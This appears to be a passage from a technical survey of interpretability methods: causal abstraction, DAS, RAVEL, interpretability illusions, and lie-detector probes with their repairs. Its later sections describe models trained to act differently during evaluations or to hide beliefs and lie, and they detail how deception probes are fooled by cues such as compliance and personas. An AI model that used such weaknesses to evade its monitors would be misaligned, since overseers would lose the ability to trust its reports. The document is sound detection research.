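1. Run the model on a base prompt, "Zurich is in the country of". It answers "Switzerland".
2. Run it on a source prompt, "Berlin is a large city", and record the feature's value at the last token of "Berlin".
3. Run the base prompt again, but replace the feature's value at the last token of "Zurich" with the recorded one.
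4. Read the answer. If it is now "Germany", the answer followed the feature.

For a direction v of length 1, the third step changes the base activations h_B to

h′ = h_B + (v·h_S − v·h_B)v,

where h_S is the source's activations. Everything at right angles to v stays as it was. With so many countries, a country feature will probably need a set of perpendicular directions, called a subspace, and each direction adds one such term. For an SAE unit, the added term is (f_S − f_B)d.

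### Choosing the source

Berlin is a useful source for Zurich because people speak German in both cities, so the country differs and the language doesn't. Geneva is also in Switzerland, but people there speak French, so only the language differs. With Paris, both differ. If the investigator also asks the model to complete "People in Zurich speak", each reading predicts a pair of answers:

| The feature responds to | Later layers use it for | Source Berlin | Source Geneva | Source Paris |
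|---|---|---|---|---|
| country | country | Germany, German | no change | France, German |
| country | country and language | Germany, German | no change | France, French |
| language | language | no change | Switzerland, French | Switzerland, French |
| language | language and country | no change | probably France, French | France, French |
| both | both, separately | Germany, German | Switzerland, French | France, French |
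| either | nothing | no change | no change | no change |

A randomly chosen source will usually differ from Zurich in both country and language, as Paris does, and three of the readings then predict the same answers. Swaps from Berlin and Geneva distinguish these readings. Geneva is especially helpful when a swap from Paris has changed both answers. A feature that represents only country has the same value for Zurich and Geneva, so if the Geneva swap changes either answer, the feature must also carry information about language.

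We would also expect the result in the last row if the network keeps a second copy of the information, or if the investigator picked the wrong layer or token. A quick check is to swap the whole activation at the same place. If that doesn't change the answer either, the test gives little evidence about any feature there.

The table's entry for "both" is for a feature with at least two directions. If the feature is a single direction that rises equally with two yes-or-no properties, later layers receive the same value whichever property raised it, so swaps from the two kinds of source would have the same effect.

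The same scheme works for evaluation awareness in the model that Donnelly and colleagues trained to write § during evaluations. The base would be an exam question with a statement that this is not an evaluation, and the concept-only source would be the same question with the opposite statement. If the feature represents evaluation, swapping in its value from this source should make the model write §. The cue-only source would keep the base's statement but present the question without its exam layout.

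### Causal abstraction

The theory behind this test is causal abstraction. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, use it as a common language for many interpretability methods, including activation patching, SAEs and steering. An investigator writes the hypothesis as a small algorithm and states which part of the network corresponds to each of its variables. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if intervening on a variable and on its counterpart always has matching results. As *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* writes the condition,

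τ(Run(L with intervention i)) = Run(H with intervention ω(i)),

where L is the network, H is the algorithm, τ translates the network's states into the algorithm's, and ω translates the interventions.

One of its examples is a task with two pairs of objects, where the correct answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. The proposed algorithm first computes B₁, whether the first pair matches, and B₂, whether the second does, and then compares them. If the base is a circle and a square followed by two stars, B₁ is "no" and B₂ is "yes", so the answer is "no". If the source's first pair matches, copying its B₁ into the base makes the algorithm answer "yes". Copying whatever represents B₁ in the network from the source to the base should make the network answer "yes" too.

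The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network gives the algorithm's answer. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) explains that a perfect score on every variable means that every possible intervention has the same effect in the network and the algorithm. In practice, investigators test only a sample of swaps, and a poor sample can hide a feature's reliance on the cue. Suppose a feature detects only the cue but fully controls the output. If the sources were drawn at random from the first section's thousand texts, it would score 98% as a concept feature, because concept and cue agree in 98% of those texts.

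### Searching for a direction

Sometimes no neuron or group of neurons matches a variable. In the network trained on pairs of objects, researchers found no matching group, but they did find a match after rotating the activation space with distributed alignment search (DAS), a method introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023).

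DAS keeps the network's weights fixed and starts with k arbitrary perpendicular directions at a chosen layer. It swaps the values along them between many pairs of inputs, and gradient descent adjusts the directions to minimise

−log p(answer that the algorithm gives | base input after the swap).

The investigator then measures interchange intervention accuracy on new pairs. The investigator must search manually for the right k, the number of dimensions to swap. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) presents a later version, Boundless DAS, that learns this number instead.

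DAS searches for whatever variable the investigator names, so its success doesn't show what an existing feature represents. Someone who wants to interpret a particular SAE unit should swap that unit's value directly, without training anything. DAS is more useful after the unit has failed that test, for finding out whether the network represents the concept somewhere else.

### Cities in RAVEL

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, built a benchmark to measure how well different methods find features that control one attribute and leave others alone. It covers five kinds of entity, including 3,552 cities with six attributes: country, language, continent, time zone, latitude and longitude. Two scores describe a feature for, say, country:

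- Cause is the share of swaps after which the answer about the country becomes the source's.
- Iso is the share of swaps after which the answer about another attribute stays as it was, averaged over the other attributes.

If the feature's value for Paris is replaced with its value for Tokyo, the model should place Paris in Japan (measured by Cause) but still answer that people there speak French (measured by Iso). The overall score is the average, ½(Cause + Iso). The tests mainly use prompts that the model answers correctly without a swap, so a method that changed nothing would have a Cause near 0, an Iso near 1 and an overall score of about 50%. A method that perfectly copied every attribute would also score about 50%.

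Huang and colleagues tested each method at every layer of Llama 2 7B, at the last token of the entity's name, and reported the best layer:

| Method | How it chooses what to swap | Score on new entities | Score on new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | Everything | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| Principal components | Directions of greatest variation that help a classifier | 39.5% | 39.1% |
| SAE | Units that help a classifier | 48.6% | 46.8% |
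| Adversarial probe | Directions whose removal hides the attribute from a classifier | 48.8% | 50.9% |
| Neuron mask | Neurons, by training on swaps | 52.2% | 49.8% |
| Multi-task neuron mask | The same, also trained to preserve other attributes | 53.7% | 53.9% |
| DAS | Directions, by training on swaps | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| Multi-task DAS | The same, also trained to preserve other attributes | 60.1% | 65.6% |

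The methods that never trained on swaps did little better than 50%. The SAE was also at a disadvantage because its swaps wrote its imperfect reconstruction back into the model. Multi-task DAS minimises the DAS loss plus the average error on the other attributes. It did best while swapping only about 160 of the 4,096 dimensions (4%). Features with more dimensions generally raised Cause and lowered Iso.

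Preserving the other attributes matters because ordinary DAS doesn't penalize changes to them. When Huang and colleagues swapped the continent feature found by DAS, the time zone answer also changed in 62% of cases. Multi-task training mostly fixed this, but it couldn't separate country from language, or latitude from longitude. All five methods that trained on labels or swaps had difficulty with these pairs.

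Huang and colleagues attribute this to seemingly unavoidable ripple effects, where changing one attribute changes the other. The feature might carry both country and language, or only the country, from which later layers work out the language. In the second case the Iso score penalises a sensible inference, since people in a Japanese city probably speak Japanese. RAVEL can't distinguish these explanations by varying only the question, because its sources typically differ from the base in several attributes at once. Matched sources such as Geneva and Zurich, which share a country but differ in main language, could distinguish them.

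Later studies have carried RAVEL over to newer models:

- *MIB* (2025), a broader benchmark, found that swapping the whole activation in Gemma 2 2B failed to separate the attributes, while DAS found a meaningful signal in the middle layers.
- *SAEBench* (2025) uses RAVEL to grade SAEs. As a target for them, it trained a combination of the two multi-task methods, which scored 0.87. This isn't directly comparable with 65.6%, partly because it tests fewer attributes and leaves out latitude and longitude.
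- *HyperDAS* (2025) questions the habit of looking only at the last token of a name, since information about an entity isn't always there.
- *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) used multi-task DAS to isolate the language of cities in Llama 3.1 8B, and found the best place to swap at layer 14.
- *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026), from November, still uses the protocol from *MIB*, in which half of the test pairs ask about the swapped attribute.

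### Directions that wake a dormant pathway

A swap can produce the right answer through a direction that the network doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a tiny network that copies its input x to its output. Its three hidden units have values (x, 0, x), and the output is their weighted sum, with weights 0, 2 and 1. The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero, so only the third carries the input to the output.

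We can now swap from an input of 5 into an input of 1, along the direction halfway between the first two units. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2×2 + 1 = 5. The swap succeeds perfectly without changing the third unit, because it passes the difference in the first unit's value between the inputs to the second unit, which normally does nothing.

They found something similar in GPT-2 Small. In a typical prompt, Mary and John visit a store, and the text breaks off after "John gave a bottle of milk to". The model has to continue with "Mary", and it partly does so by tracking which name came first. They used DAS to find a direction for this order among the neurons of layer 8, and another in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. Then they removed the part of each direction that the relevant later computation ignores:

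| What they swapped | Fall in the model's preference for the correct name | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons: learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Neurons: same, without the ignored part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Neurons: everything | −8% | 0.0% |
| Residual stream: learned direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream: same, without the ignored part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Residual stream: everything | 123.6% | 54.8% |

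A fall of more than 100% means the model prefers the wrong name on average. The direction among the neurons depends heavily on a part that can't affect the output by itself, and swapping all the neurons at once has no such effect. The direction in the residual stream passes both checks.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that this is a fact about how networks distribute information, not an illusion. They point out that the tiny network's supposedly genuine third unit fails the same test, because the swap gives 1.8 instead of 5 when the unit's ignored part is removed. But that result depends on leaving the remaining part of the direction at its shortened length. Rescaling that part to length 1, as the swap formula requires, makes the swap give 5 again. The suspicious direction also gives 5 when rescaled,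 because the tiny network's output responds to only one direction in the hidden layer, and both reduce to that one once their ignored parts are removed. The example therefore can't show that the test works either. Makelov and colleagues themselves call the distinction artificial in a network this small.

The disagreement about GPT-2 matters more in practice. Wu and colleagues regard 4.2% as a failure to find anything, given that the model gets the task right more than 90% of the time. They add that the model's preference for the correct name can fall by a large percentage without changing its answer. If the probability of that name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025, the preference falls by about 50%, but the answer is the same. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often contribute to the same task, so one component may matter even if changing it alone doesn't flip many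 answers.

Wu and colleagues also criticise an experiment on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, because it trained each direction on a single pair of facts. A direction trained this way may simply return the source input's answer.

Both groups found a direction in the residual stream that flips most answers (about 70% for Wu and colleagues) and found nothing comparable among the neurons. Requiring high accuracy on unseen pairs would have ruled out the suspicious direction, whatever it is called. A direction is also suspect if swapping it changes the answer but swapping the entire layer around it does not.

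### Maps that can fit any algorithm

DAS only rotates the activations, which is a linear map, but the definition of causal abstraction also allows non-linear maps. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that with unrestricted maps, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that solves the task. The proof needs a few further assumptions, mainly that every input leaves a distinct activation at each layer and that, for any given output, each layer has an activation that produces it. Roughly, a flexible enough map can identify the inputs from their activations, work out the answer the algorithm would give and substitute an activation that produces that answer.

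Their experiments show that such maps can be learned. They trained reversible neural networks to transform the activations before each swap and transform them back afterwards. On the task with Mary and John, these maps reached 100% accuracy even in language models with random weights, which can't do the task. Linear maps came close to 100% only in fully trained models.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* accepts the theorem but argues that a map can give control over a network's behaviour on known inputs without explaining that behaviour, and that a good explanation should also predict what the network does on new inputs. For example, if a child really compares pairs in the way the algorithm describes, the same internal state should represent sameness for arrows as well as faces.

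Results from Sutter and colleagues support this requirement. Their flexible map failed when the test sentences used different names from the training sentences. It did well on new sentences with familiar names, so an ordinary held-out set would not have exposed the failure. For a country feature, it would be safer to hold out whole countries as well as cities. Running the same search on a copy of the model with random weights is another useful control.

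Restricting the search to linear maps helps, but linearity is still an assumption. Sutter and colleagues found that even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, which suggests that the maps had learned part of the task themselves.

### Activations that no input produces

Each value in an interchange intervention comes from a real input, but the combination may not occur for any real input. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, where the natural activations fill a disc of radius r. The base is at (0, r) and the source at (r, 0), both measured from the centre. Copying the source's first coordinate into the base gives (r, r), which is 1.41r from the centre and outside the disc. They prove that some swaps will land outside the natural region unless that region is a box aligned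 with the swapped coordinates.

A swap is more likely to produce unnatural activations when the concept and its cue nearly always occur together. Their natural activations then lie along a narrow diagonal, and a swap that changes only one of them moves the activations off that diagonal. Grant and colleagues found that DAS, SAE reconstructions and adding average differences all produced activations measurably different from natural ones in real language models.

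Swapping a feature's value can produce activations that differ from those on real inputs. This is harmless if later layers ignore the difference, but it can mislead if the difference activates something that is silent on real inputs. In one small circuit, researchers moved two inputs from class B to class A by adding the average difference between the classes. One of them crossed over only because the change switched on a unit that no natural input of either class activates. Such a change may also alter the answer in one context but have no visible effect in another, so they recommend reporting how far the activations moved and repeating the test in different contexts.

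They also propose adding a term to the training objective for the directions to keep swapped activations realistic. The term pulls each swapped activation towards the average of natural activations that have the values the swap is meant to produce. In a model with 7 billion parameters, giving this term a small weight made the activations more natural without lowering accuracy. The term doesn't guarantee that normally inactive pathways stay inactive, and they have no general way to tell harmful differences between swapped and natural activations from harmless ones.

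The discordant inputs from a factorial design provide a similar check without any training. After replacing Zurich's country value with Berlin's, an investigator can compare the resulting activation with those for real German cities. If it lies far from all of them, the answer "Germany" is weaker evidence.

### What a successful swap establishes

If sources like Berlin change the answer about the country, sources like Geneva change nothing, and both results hold for new countries and prompts, then the feature carries information about country and not language. Changing the feature is then enough to change the model's answer on inputs like those tested. This is stronger evidence than a matching label or a steering effect, because the feature's natural response and its effect on the output both indicate the same property.

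A successful swap doesn't show that the network relies on this feature alone. The Othello network responded correctly to edits to its internal board state even in positions where it probably also had a simpler way to find legal moves. A successful swap also doesn't rule out cues that the source inputs didn't vary separately from the concept. Zurich and Berlin differ in both country and currency, while Zurich and Geneva share both, so a currency feature that the model uses to work out the country could pass both tests. Swapping between Berlin and Vienna would reveal such a feature, since they share a language and a currency but not a country.

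A feature can also score perfectly and still be made up of simpler parts. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* reports perfect matches both for equality and for entailment between words, as when "tulip" implies "flower". Further analysis showed that the entailment representation broke down into representations of the individual words, while the equality representation did not break down into the objects compared. If a feature stores two words, swapping it transfers both, and later layers can compute the relation from them. To detect this, an investigator has to swap parts of the feature separately and test the model on the words as well as the relation.

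## Repairing a detector that follows the cue

When a test shows that a detector follows the cue, the natural remedy is to retrain it on examples where the cue gives the wrong answer, as Devbunova did with the four-cell probe for evaluation awareness. An investigator without such examples can try to delete the features that represent the cue or erase the cue's direction from the activations. Lie detection is a good case for comparing these repairs because researchers have built many probes for truth and repeatedly found that they followed something other than truth.

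### Early truth probes

Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes on a language model's activations on labelled statements such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya". Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt these probes for Meta's LLaMA 30B and tested them on negated sentences. At one layer, the probes correctly classified 82% of scientific facts, a subject missing from their training data, but only 37% of negated facts. Adding the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on negated facts to only 57%.

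A probe with no information about negated sentences would get half of them right. A score of 37% suggests that the probes responded to "The earth doesn't orbit the sun" much as they did to "The earth orbits the sun". This would happen if they followed familiar combinations of words.

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) proposed a method that needs no labels, called contrast-consistent search. It takes a question, appends "Yes" to one copy and "No" to another, and trains a probe to give the two texts probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ that minimise

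[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term makes the probabilities add up to 1, and the second pushes one of them towards zero. The hope was that few features other than truth would satisfy both conditions.

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that any yes-or-no property of the question can satisfy them. For example, let h be 1 if the question contains the letter q, and 0 otherwise. If p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h, both terms are zero.

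They also showed that this happens in practice, using prompts that asked whether a film review was positive. A random half of the prompts ended with "Banana" and the rest with "Shed". Accuracy on the reviews fell to chance for all three unsupervised methods they tried, and many of the probes perfectly separated the prompts by their last word. When the prompts instead included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes predicted Alice's opinion. Even then, Farquhar and colleagues couldn't tell whether the feature represented what Alice thinks or only whether the word "positive" or "negative" in her opinion matches the one in the answer.

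In contrast-consistent search, normalising the "Yes" and "No" texts separately is meant to remove the most obvious distraction, the difference between them. But *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that the next most prominent feature may not be knowledge. In Levinstein and Herrmann's experiments, normalising didn't even remove the first distraction. At one layer, their probes gave plain statements an average probability of 0.99 and negated ones 0.01, although about half of each group were true.

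Levinstein and Herrmann also argue that stricter consistency rules wouldn't solve the problem. "True and commonly believed" obeys the rules of probability just as "true" does, because any statement and its negation have probabilities that add up to 1. Labels don't fully solve it either, since people can label only statements whose truth they are sure of, and most of those are commonly believed. To separate two such properties, a researcher needs statements that have one but not the other.

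### Fifteen false personas

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, built a large set of such statements. They asked Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B 1,486 yes-or-no questions. Each model answered every question once as a helpful assistant and once under one of 15 "anti-factual" personas, for a total of 8,916 answers. Five personas exist in real life (such as a flat-earther), five come from fiction (such as a citizen of Star Trek's Federation) and five from history (such as a medieval physician). The assistant's answers are true and the personas' answers are false.

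In this dataset, a probe can tell true answers from false ones just by recognising the persona's system prompt, the instructions that come before the question. The researchers therefore made a second version, in which true and false answers both come after the persona's prompt. For example, "You are a staunch conspiracy theorist" precedes both "The Moon landing was real" and "The Moon landing was faked."

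They also wrote three tests that set truth against a possible cue:

- **Likelihood.** The model plays a quiz in which false answers earn points. After 16 rounds of mostly false answers, a false answer is more likely than a true one on every test question.
- **Persona belief.** The system prompt says that Nora privately takes 7 × 6 to be 13, but that the reply may agree or disagree with this view. The true answer contradicts Nora's belief.
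- **Compliance.** The system prompt requires a number in square brackets. Asked for 7 + 6, the true answer "(13)" breaks this rule and the false answer "[11]" obeys it. Other prompts require parentheses, so the type of bracket doesn't give the answer away.

They tested eight earlier probes and a chat-adapted version of one of them. The probes differ mainly in their training data. The table shows the AUROCs of five of these probes for ranking true answers above false ones on Llama 3.3 70B, with the repaired probe in the last row.

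| Probe | What separates honest from dishonest training examples | Personas, own prompts | Personas, shared prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts in chat format | Whether a stated fact is true | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| RepE | An instruction to be honest or untruthful | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Role-play | Whether a character deceives someone | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
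| Did-You-Lie | An instruction to be honest or deceptive | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| DolusChat | Whether a reply repeats or contradicts the prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| Repaired | Truth, including true answers that disobey | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The probes do well when each answer follows its own prompt, but some do much worse when both follow the persona's prompt. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) introduced the Did-You-Lie probe, which asks the model "Did you lie?" after its answer and reads the activations on the reply. Its AUROC falls from 0.901 to 0.328 when the answers share the persona's prompt. The shared version presents inserted text as the model's own, but this alone doesn't explain the failure, because the AUROC rose to 0.991 when von Klinski and colleagues placed both answers after the ordinary assistant prompt.

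Training data can't explain all the differences either. Another of the eight probes uses almost the same statements and instructions as RepE, but a different fitting method and layer. On the shared prompt it scored 0.438, compared with 0.824 for RepE.

### What a score near zero reveals

The DolusChat probe's AUROC of 0.032 on compliance means it ranked the false, obedient answer above the true, disobedient one about 97% of the time. So it must detect something that reliably separates the two kinds of answer. Reversing its output would raise its AUROC on this test to 0.968 but lower it on the persona data from 0.901 to 0.099.

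However, the score doesn't show that the probe ignores truth. Let the probe's output be

αT + βK + noise,

where T is 1 for a true answer and K is 1 for an answer that obeys the prompt. In the compliance test, true answers average α and false ones average β. If the noise is normal with standard deviation σ,

AUROC = Φ((α − β)/(σ√2)),

and a value of 0.032 means that β exceeds α by about 2.6σ. The truth effect α could be zero, or it could be large and the compliance effect larger still.

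To find out which, a researcher could add the two missing kinds of answer, "[13]", which is true and obedient, and "(11)", which is false and disobedient. The gap between the probe's average outputs for these is α + β. If the effects are additive, this gap and the α − β from the existing test are enough to calculate both. The repaired probe's perfect score of 1.000 shows only that truth outweighs compliance, so the researcher could also check whether it hides a strong response to compliance, as a perfect AUROC did in Klein's example.

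It is also unclear exactly which cue the DolusChat probe follows. Its training examples differ in whether they contradict the system prompt, which makes such contradictions a plausible guess, but two results conflict with it. The probe perfectly ranked the true answers in the persona belief test, even though they contradict what the prompt says about Nora's view. It also did well on the shared persona prompt, where a true answer is out of character. On Llama, then, the probe seems to respond to breaking an explicit format rule but not much to breaking character. On Gemma 3, a probe with the same training data scored 0.989 on compliance, so a probe has to be tested again on every model it is used for.

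### Adding true answers that disobey

The repaired probe uses simple facts about cities, Spanish words and chemical symbols. Some are stated plainly and others are negated, which addresses the weakness that Levinstein and Herrmann found. The researchers add questions where obeying the system prompt means answering falsely. For example, the prompt might say "No matter the question, always answer with No", and the question might be whether oxygen has the symbol O. The researchers label "Yes" honest and "No" dishonest. They checked that all three models give the false answer more than 99% of the two answers' combined probability, so these examples also separate truth from likelihood.

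A small calculation shows why this should work. Let T be +1 for a true answer and −1 for a false one, K be +1 for an obedient answer and −1 for a disobedient one, and the probe's score be w₁T + w₂K. A model asked to state a fact obeys by saying something true, so T = K in the ordinary examples. True answers then score w₁ + w₂, and the probe can classify them correctly by relying on either property. In the new examples T = −K, so true answers score w₁ − w₂. The probe classifies both kinds of example correctly only if w₁ > |w₂|. For weights of a fixed length, the boundary farthest from both kinds has w₂ = 0.

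Real activations are less tidy, and Kumar and colleagues showed that a probe may give a cue some weight even when the concept alone would be enough. The new examples also make up only a third of the training data, so truth and obedience are still correlated at about 0.33. A fully balanced design would reduce that correlation to zero.

On Llama, the repaired probe scored 0.980 on the persona data with separate prompts and 0.976 with the shared prompt. Not all of the improvement comes from the new examples:

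| Version of the probe | Personas, own prompts | Personas, shared prompt | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts without chat format, read at the last word | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.070 |
| Same, read at the end-of-turn token | 0.900 | 0.898 | 0.164 |
| Facts in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| With the new examples | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

Most of the gain on personas came from reading the activations at the token that ends the model's turn. The new examples raised those scores further, and they account for the whole repair on compliance. (The last version also adds the chemical symbols, but leaving those out made almost no difference.)

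More varied training data wouldn't necessarily have had the same effect. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, added fabrications, omissions and exaggerations to the training data of a probe for Mistral Small 3.1. The full mixture was never the best training set, at either of two depths or on any of four kinds of test lie. In one of the tests, models falsely deny knowing how to do something hazardous. Logistic probes trained with only the fabrications added scored 0.14 and 0.13 on that test, so they usually ranked a lie as more honest than an admission. Compliance might explain this too, because the lies in that test look like well-behaved refusals. None of the three kinds of added lie was designed to make truth conflict with good behaviour.

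### Cues that remain

Two of the three tests, likelihood and compliance, measure cues that the new training examples were designed to remove, so perfect scores on them are unsurprising. These scores are still some evidence, because the training examples dictate a yes or no answer while the compliance test dictates a format. The persona belief test is better evidence because no training example mentions anyone's private beliefs, yet the new examples raised the score from 0.791 to 1.000 on Llama and from 0.000 to 0.999 on Gemma 3.

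A probe can pass all three tests and still be unreliable. On Gemma 4, the Did-You-Lie probe scored at least 0.990 on each test but only 0.171 on the shared persona prompt. Some other cue must therefore be misleading it, and the repaired probe might also follow cues that nobody has tested.

The repaired probe isn't always the best one. When each answer followed its own prompt, RepE beat it on Gemma 3 (0.982 to 0.945) and Did-You-Lie beat it on Gemma 4 (1.000 to 0.964). With a shared prompt, DolusChat was slightly ahead on Gemma 3 (0.934 to 0.900). That 0.900 is an average, and the repaired probe scored only 0.693 for a wizard from the Harry Potter books. On all three models, it scored lowest for a fictional persona. von Klinski and colleagues suggest that the training text describes fictional worlds so fully that facts about them become entangled with facts about the real world.

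All of these falsehoods come from system prompts and single questions. Lies that a model learned in training may be harder to detect. Cooney tested four detectors on 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs and contradict them. Two of the detectors were activation probes, including Did-You-Lie. Both did much worse than on prompted lies, although Did-You-Lie could still distinguish lies from honest answers better than the other probe. A judge that read the models' written reasoning reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because the researchers had used that same reasoning to verify the beliefs.

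### Whose belief makes it a lie

A lie is usually defined as a statement the speaker believes to be false, but a model playing a flat-earther arguably has two sets of beliefs. von Klinski and colleagues count a statement as a lie if it contradicts the default belief, which is what the model consistently says as a helpful assistant with no incentive to lie. They choose this definition for safety, because a false claim may harm a user even if it fits the persona.

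If the target is the persona's belief, each AUROC becomes 1 minus its old value, because the persona in the shared version rejects every true answer and accepts every false one. The Did-You-Lie probe's 0.171 on Gemma 4 becomes 0.829, a respectable score. The probe may have failed because the model stays in character when asked "Did you lie?", since a flat-earther who has just called the Earth round should say yes. In that case, the probe would be tracking the persona's belief fairly well and would be wrong only about the assistant's.

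The choice of concept has to come before the labelling, because the training labels depend on it. This repair labels a "No" as dishonest when the model's instructions require that answer, even though the model isn't trying to mislead anyone. The resulting probe will probably flag a novelist's invented dialogue as readily as a real deception. It will probably also miss deception that involves no false statement. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some models can reliably produce this kind of deception.

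The persona data can't separate default belief from truth, because the researchers discarded every question that the assistant got wrong. A detector of truth and a detector of the assistant's beliefs would get the same scores on this data. Questions that the assistant consistently answers wrongly would separate the two, because a belief detector should rate the assistant's false answers to them as honest.

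*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* lists uniformity among its criteria for belief, meaning that the same representation works across different subjects. The repaired probe was trained on cities, translations and chemical symbols and still worked on questions about phrenology and the Moon landing, which is some evidence of uniformity. The weaker results on fictional worlds count against it.

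### Deleting features that look irrelevant

Sometimes the concept and the cue never come apart in the labelled data, so there is nothing to retrain on. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, introduced a repair for this case called SHIFT. It has four steps:

1. Find the SAE units that most affect the classifier's answers.
2. Have a person read each unit's top examples and judge whether it is relevant to the task.
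3. Set the irrelevant units to zero.
4. Optionally, retrain the classifier on the same data with those units still off.

They tested it on short biographies. The training set had only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted profession perfectly. For the small model Pythia 70M, they found 67 influential units and judged 55 of them irrelevant, mostly because they concerned gender. For Gemma 2 2B, they removed 43 of 46. They then measured accuracy on a test set with equal numbers of men and women in each profession:

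| Classifier | Pythia, all | Pythia, worst group | Gemma, all | Gemma, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 24.4% | 67.7% | 18.2% |
| Units deleted | 88.5% | 76.0% | 76.0% | 50.0% |
| Units deleted, then retrained | 93.1% | 89.0% | 95.0% | 92.9% |
| Trained on balanced data instead | 93.0% | 91.9% | 95.0% | 93.1% |

After retraining, the repaired classifiers did almost as well as ones trained on balanced data. Deleting the same number of random units changed almost nothing.

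But the biographies are an easy test, because most of the gender information is in single words such as "she". In Pythia, ten of the 55 deleted units belong to the embedding layer, where activations don't yet depend on context. Deleting only those ten gives an accuracy of 85.6%, close to the 88.5% for all 55. A new probe trained on biographies without pronouns and gendered titles reaches 93.7% without using an SAE. The experiment therefore shows that SHIFT can remove a cue that consists of a few words, but deleting the words would also remove it.

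Compliance is a harder cue to remove because no list of words covers it. Someone repairing a lie detector with SHIFT would have to identify compliance units from their top examples, and labels assigned this way are often wrong. Switching to SAE units without deleting any doesn't help. Moustafa and colleagues found that probes on SAE units in Gemma 2 27B detected lies about as well as probes on the ordinary activations.

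### Erasing the cue's direction

Erasing the cue requires labels for it but no judgement about individual features. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) introduce iterative null-space projection (INLP), which trains a linear classifier to detect the cue, removes the direction the classifier uses from every activation, and repeats the process on what is left. After 35 rounds on word embeddings, a linear classifier's accuracy at distinguishing male-associated and female-associated words fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small non-linear network could still distinguish them with 85% accuracy.

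Repeated projection also removes information unrelated to the cue. *Shielded Representations* (2023) notes that every round shortens the activations, so enough rounds would shrink them to zero. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that a single well-chosen projection hides gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds do, and changes the rest of the representation less.

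*LEACE* (2023) gives the exact condition for success. No linear classifier can detect a cue better than a constant guess if, and only if, the average activation is the same with and without it. The method makes the smallest change that achieves this. For a cue that is either present or absent, it is

x′ = x − δ · δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ),

where μ is the overall average, Σ the covariance matrix of the activations, and δ the difference between the averages with and without the cue.

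When the cue usually occurs with the concept, δ contains both. In the first section's thousand texts, δ is the cue's direction plus 0.96 times the concept's. Suppose the two directions are perpendicular, and the cue and the concept each shift the activations by 1 along their own direction, with noise of standard deviation 0.5. Erasing δ then leaves only the combination C − 0.96K. Its average is 0.04 in texts with both the concept and the cue and 0 in texts with neither, so it barely separates them. The AUROC for the concept falls from 0.92 to 0.53. But among texts that have the concept, the combination still separates those with the cue from those without it, with an AUROC of 0.84.

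He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove that some conflict of this kind is unavoidable. A short version of the argument considers any linear score with an average of m₁ in texts with the concept and m₀ in texts without it. Suppose the cue makes no difference to these averages within either group. Then across all texts,

average with the cue − average without the cue = r(m₁ − m₀),

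where r is how much more common the concept is when the cue is present (0.96 in the thousand texts). LEACE forces the left side to be zero. Unless r is zero, m₁ must then equal m₀, and the score no longer detects the concept. An eraser therefore can't hide the cue both overall and within each group while keeping a linear signal of the concept.

Their solution, TC-LEACE, equalises the averages only within each group, without trying to hide the cue overall. They tested it on chest X-rays, where the concept was a collapsed lung and the cue was a chest tube used to treat it. TC-LEACE recovered most of the accuracy that a linear classifier had lost after LEACE, and the tube remained about as hard to detect within each group as after LEACE. Ravfogel and colleagues had already used a similar idea in some experiments, training each round's classifier on examples from a single class.

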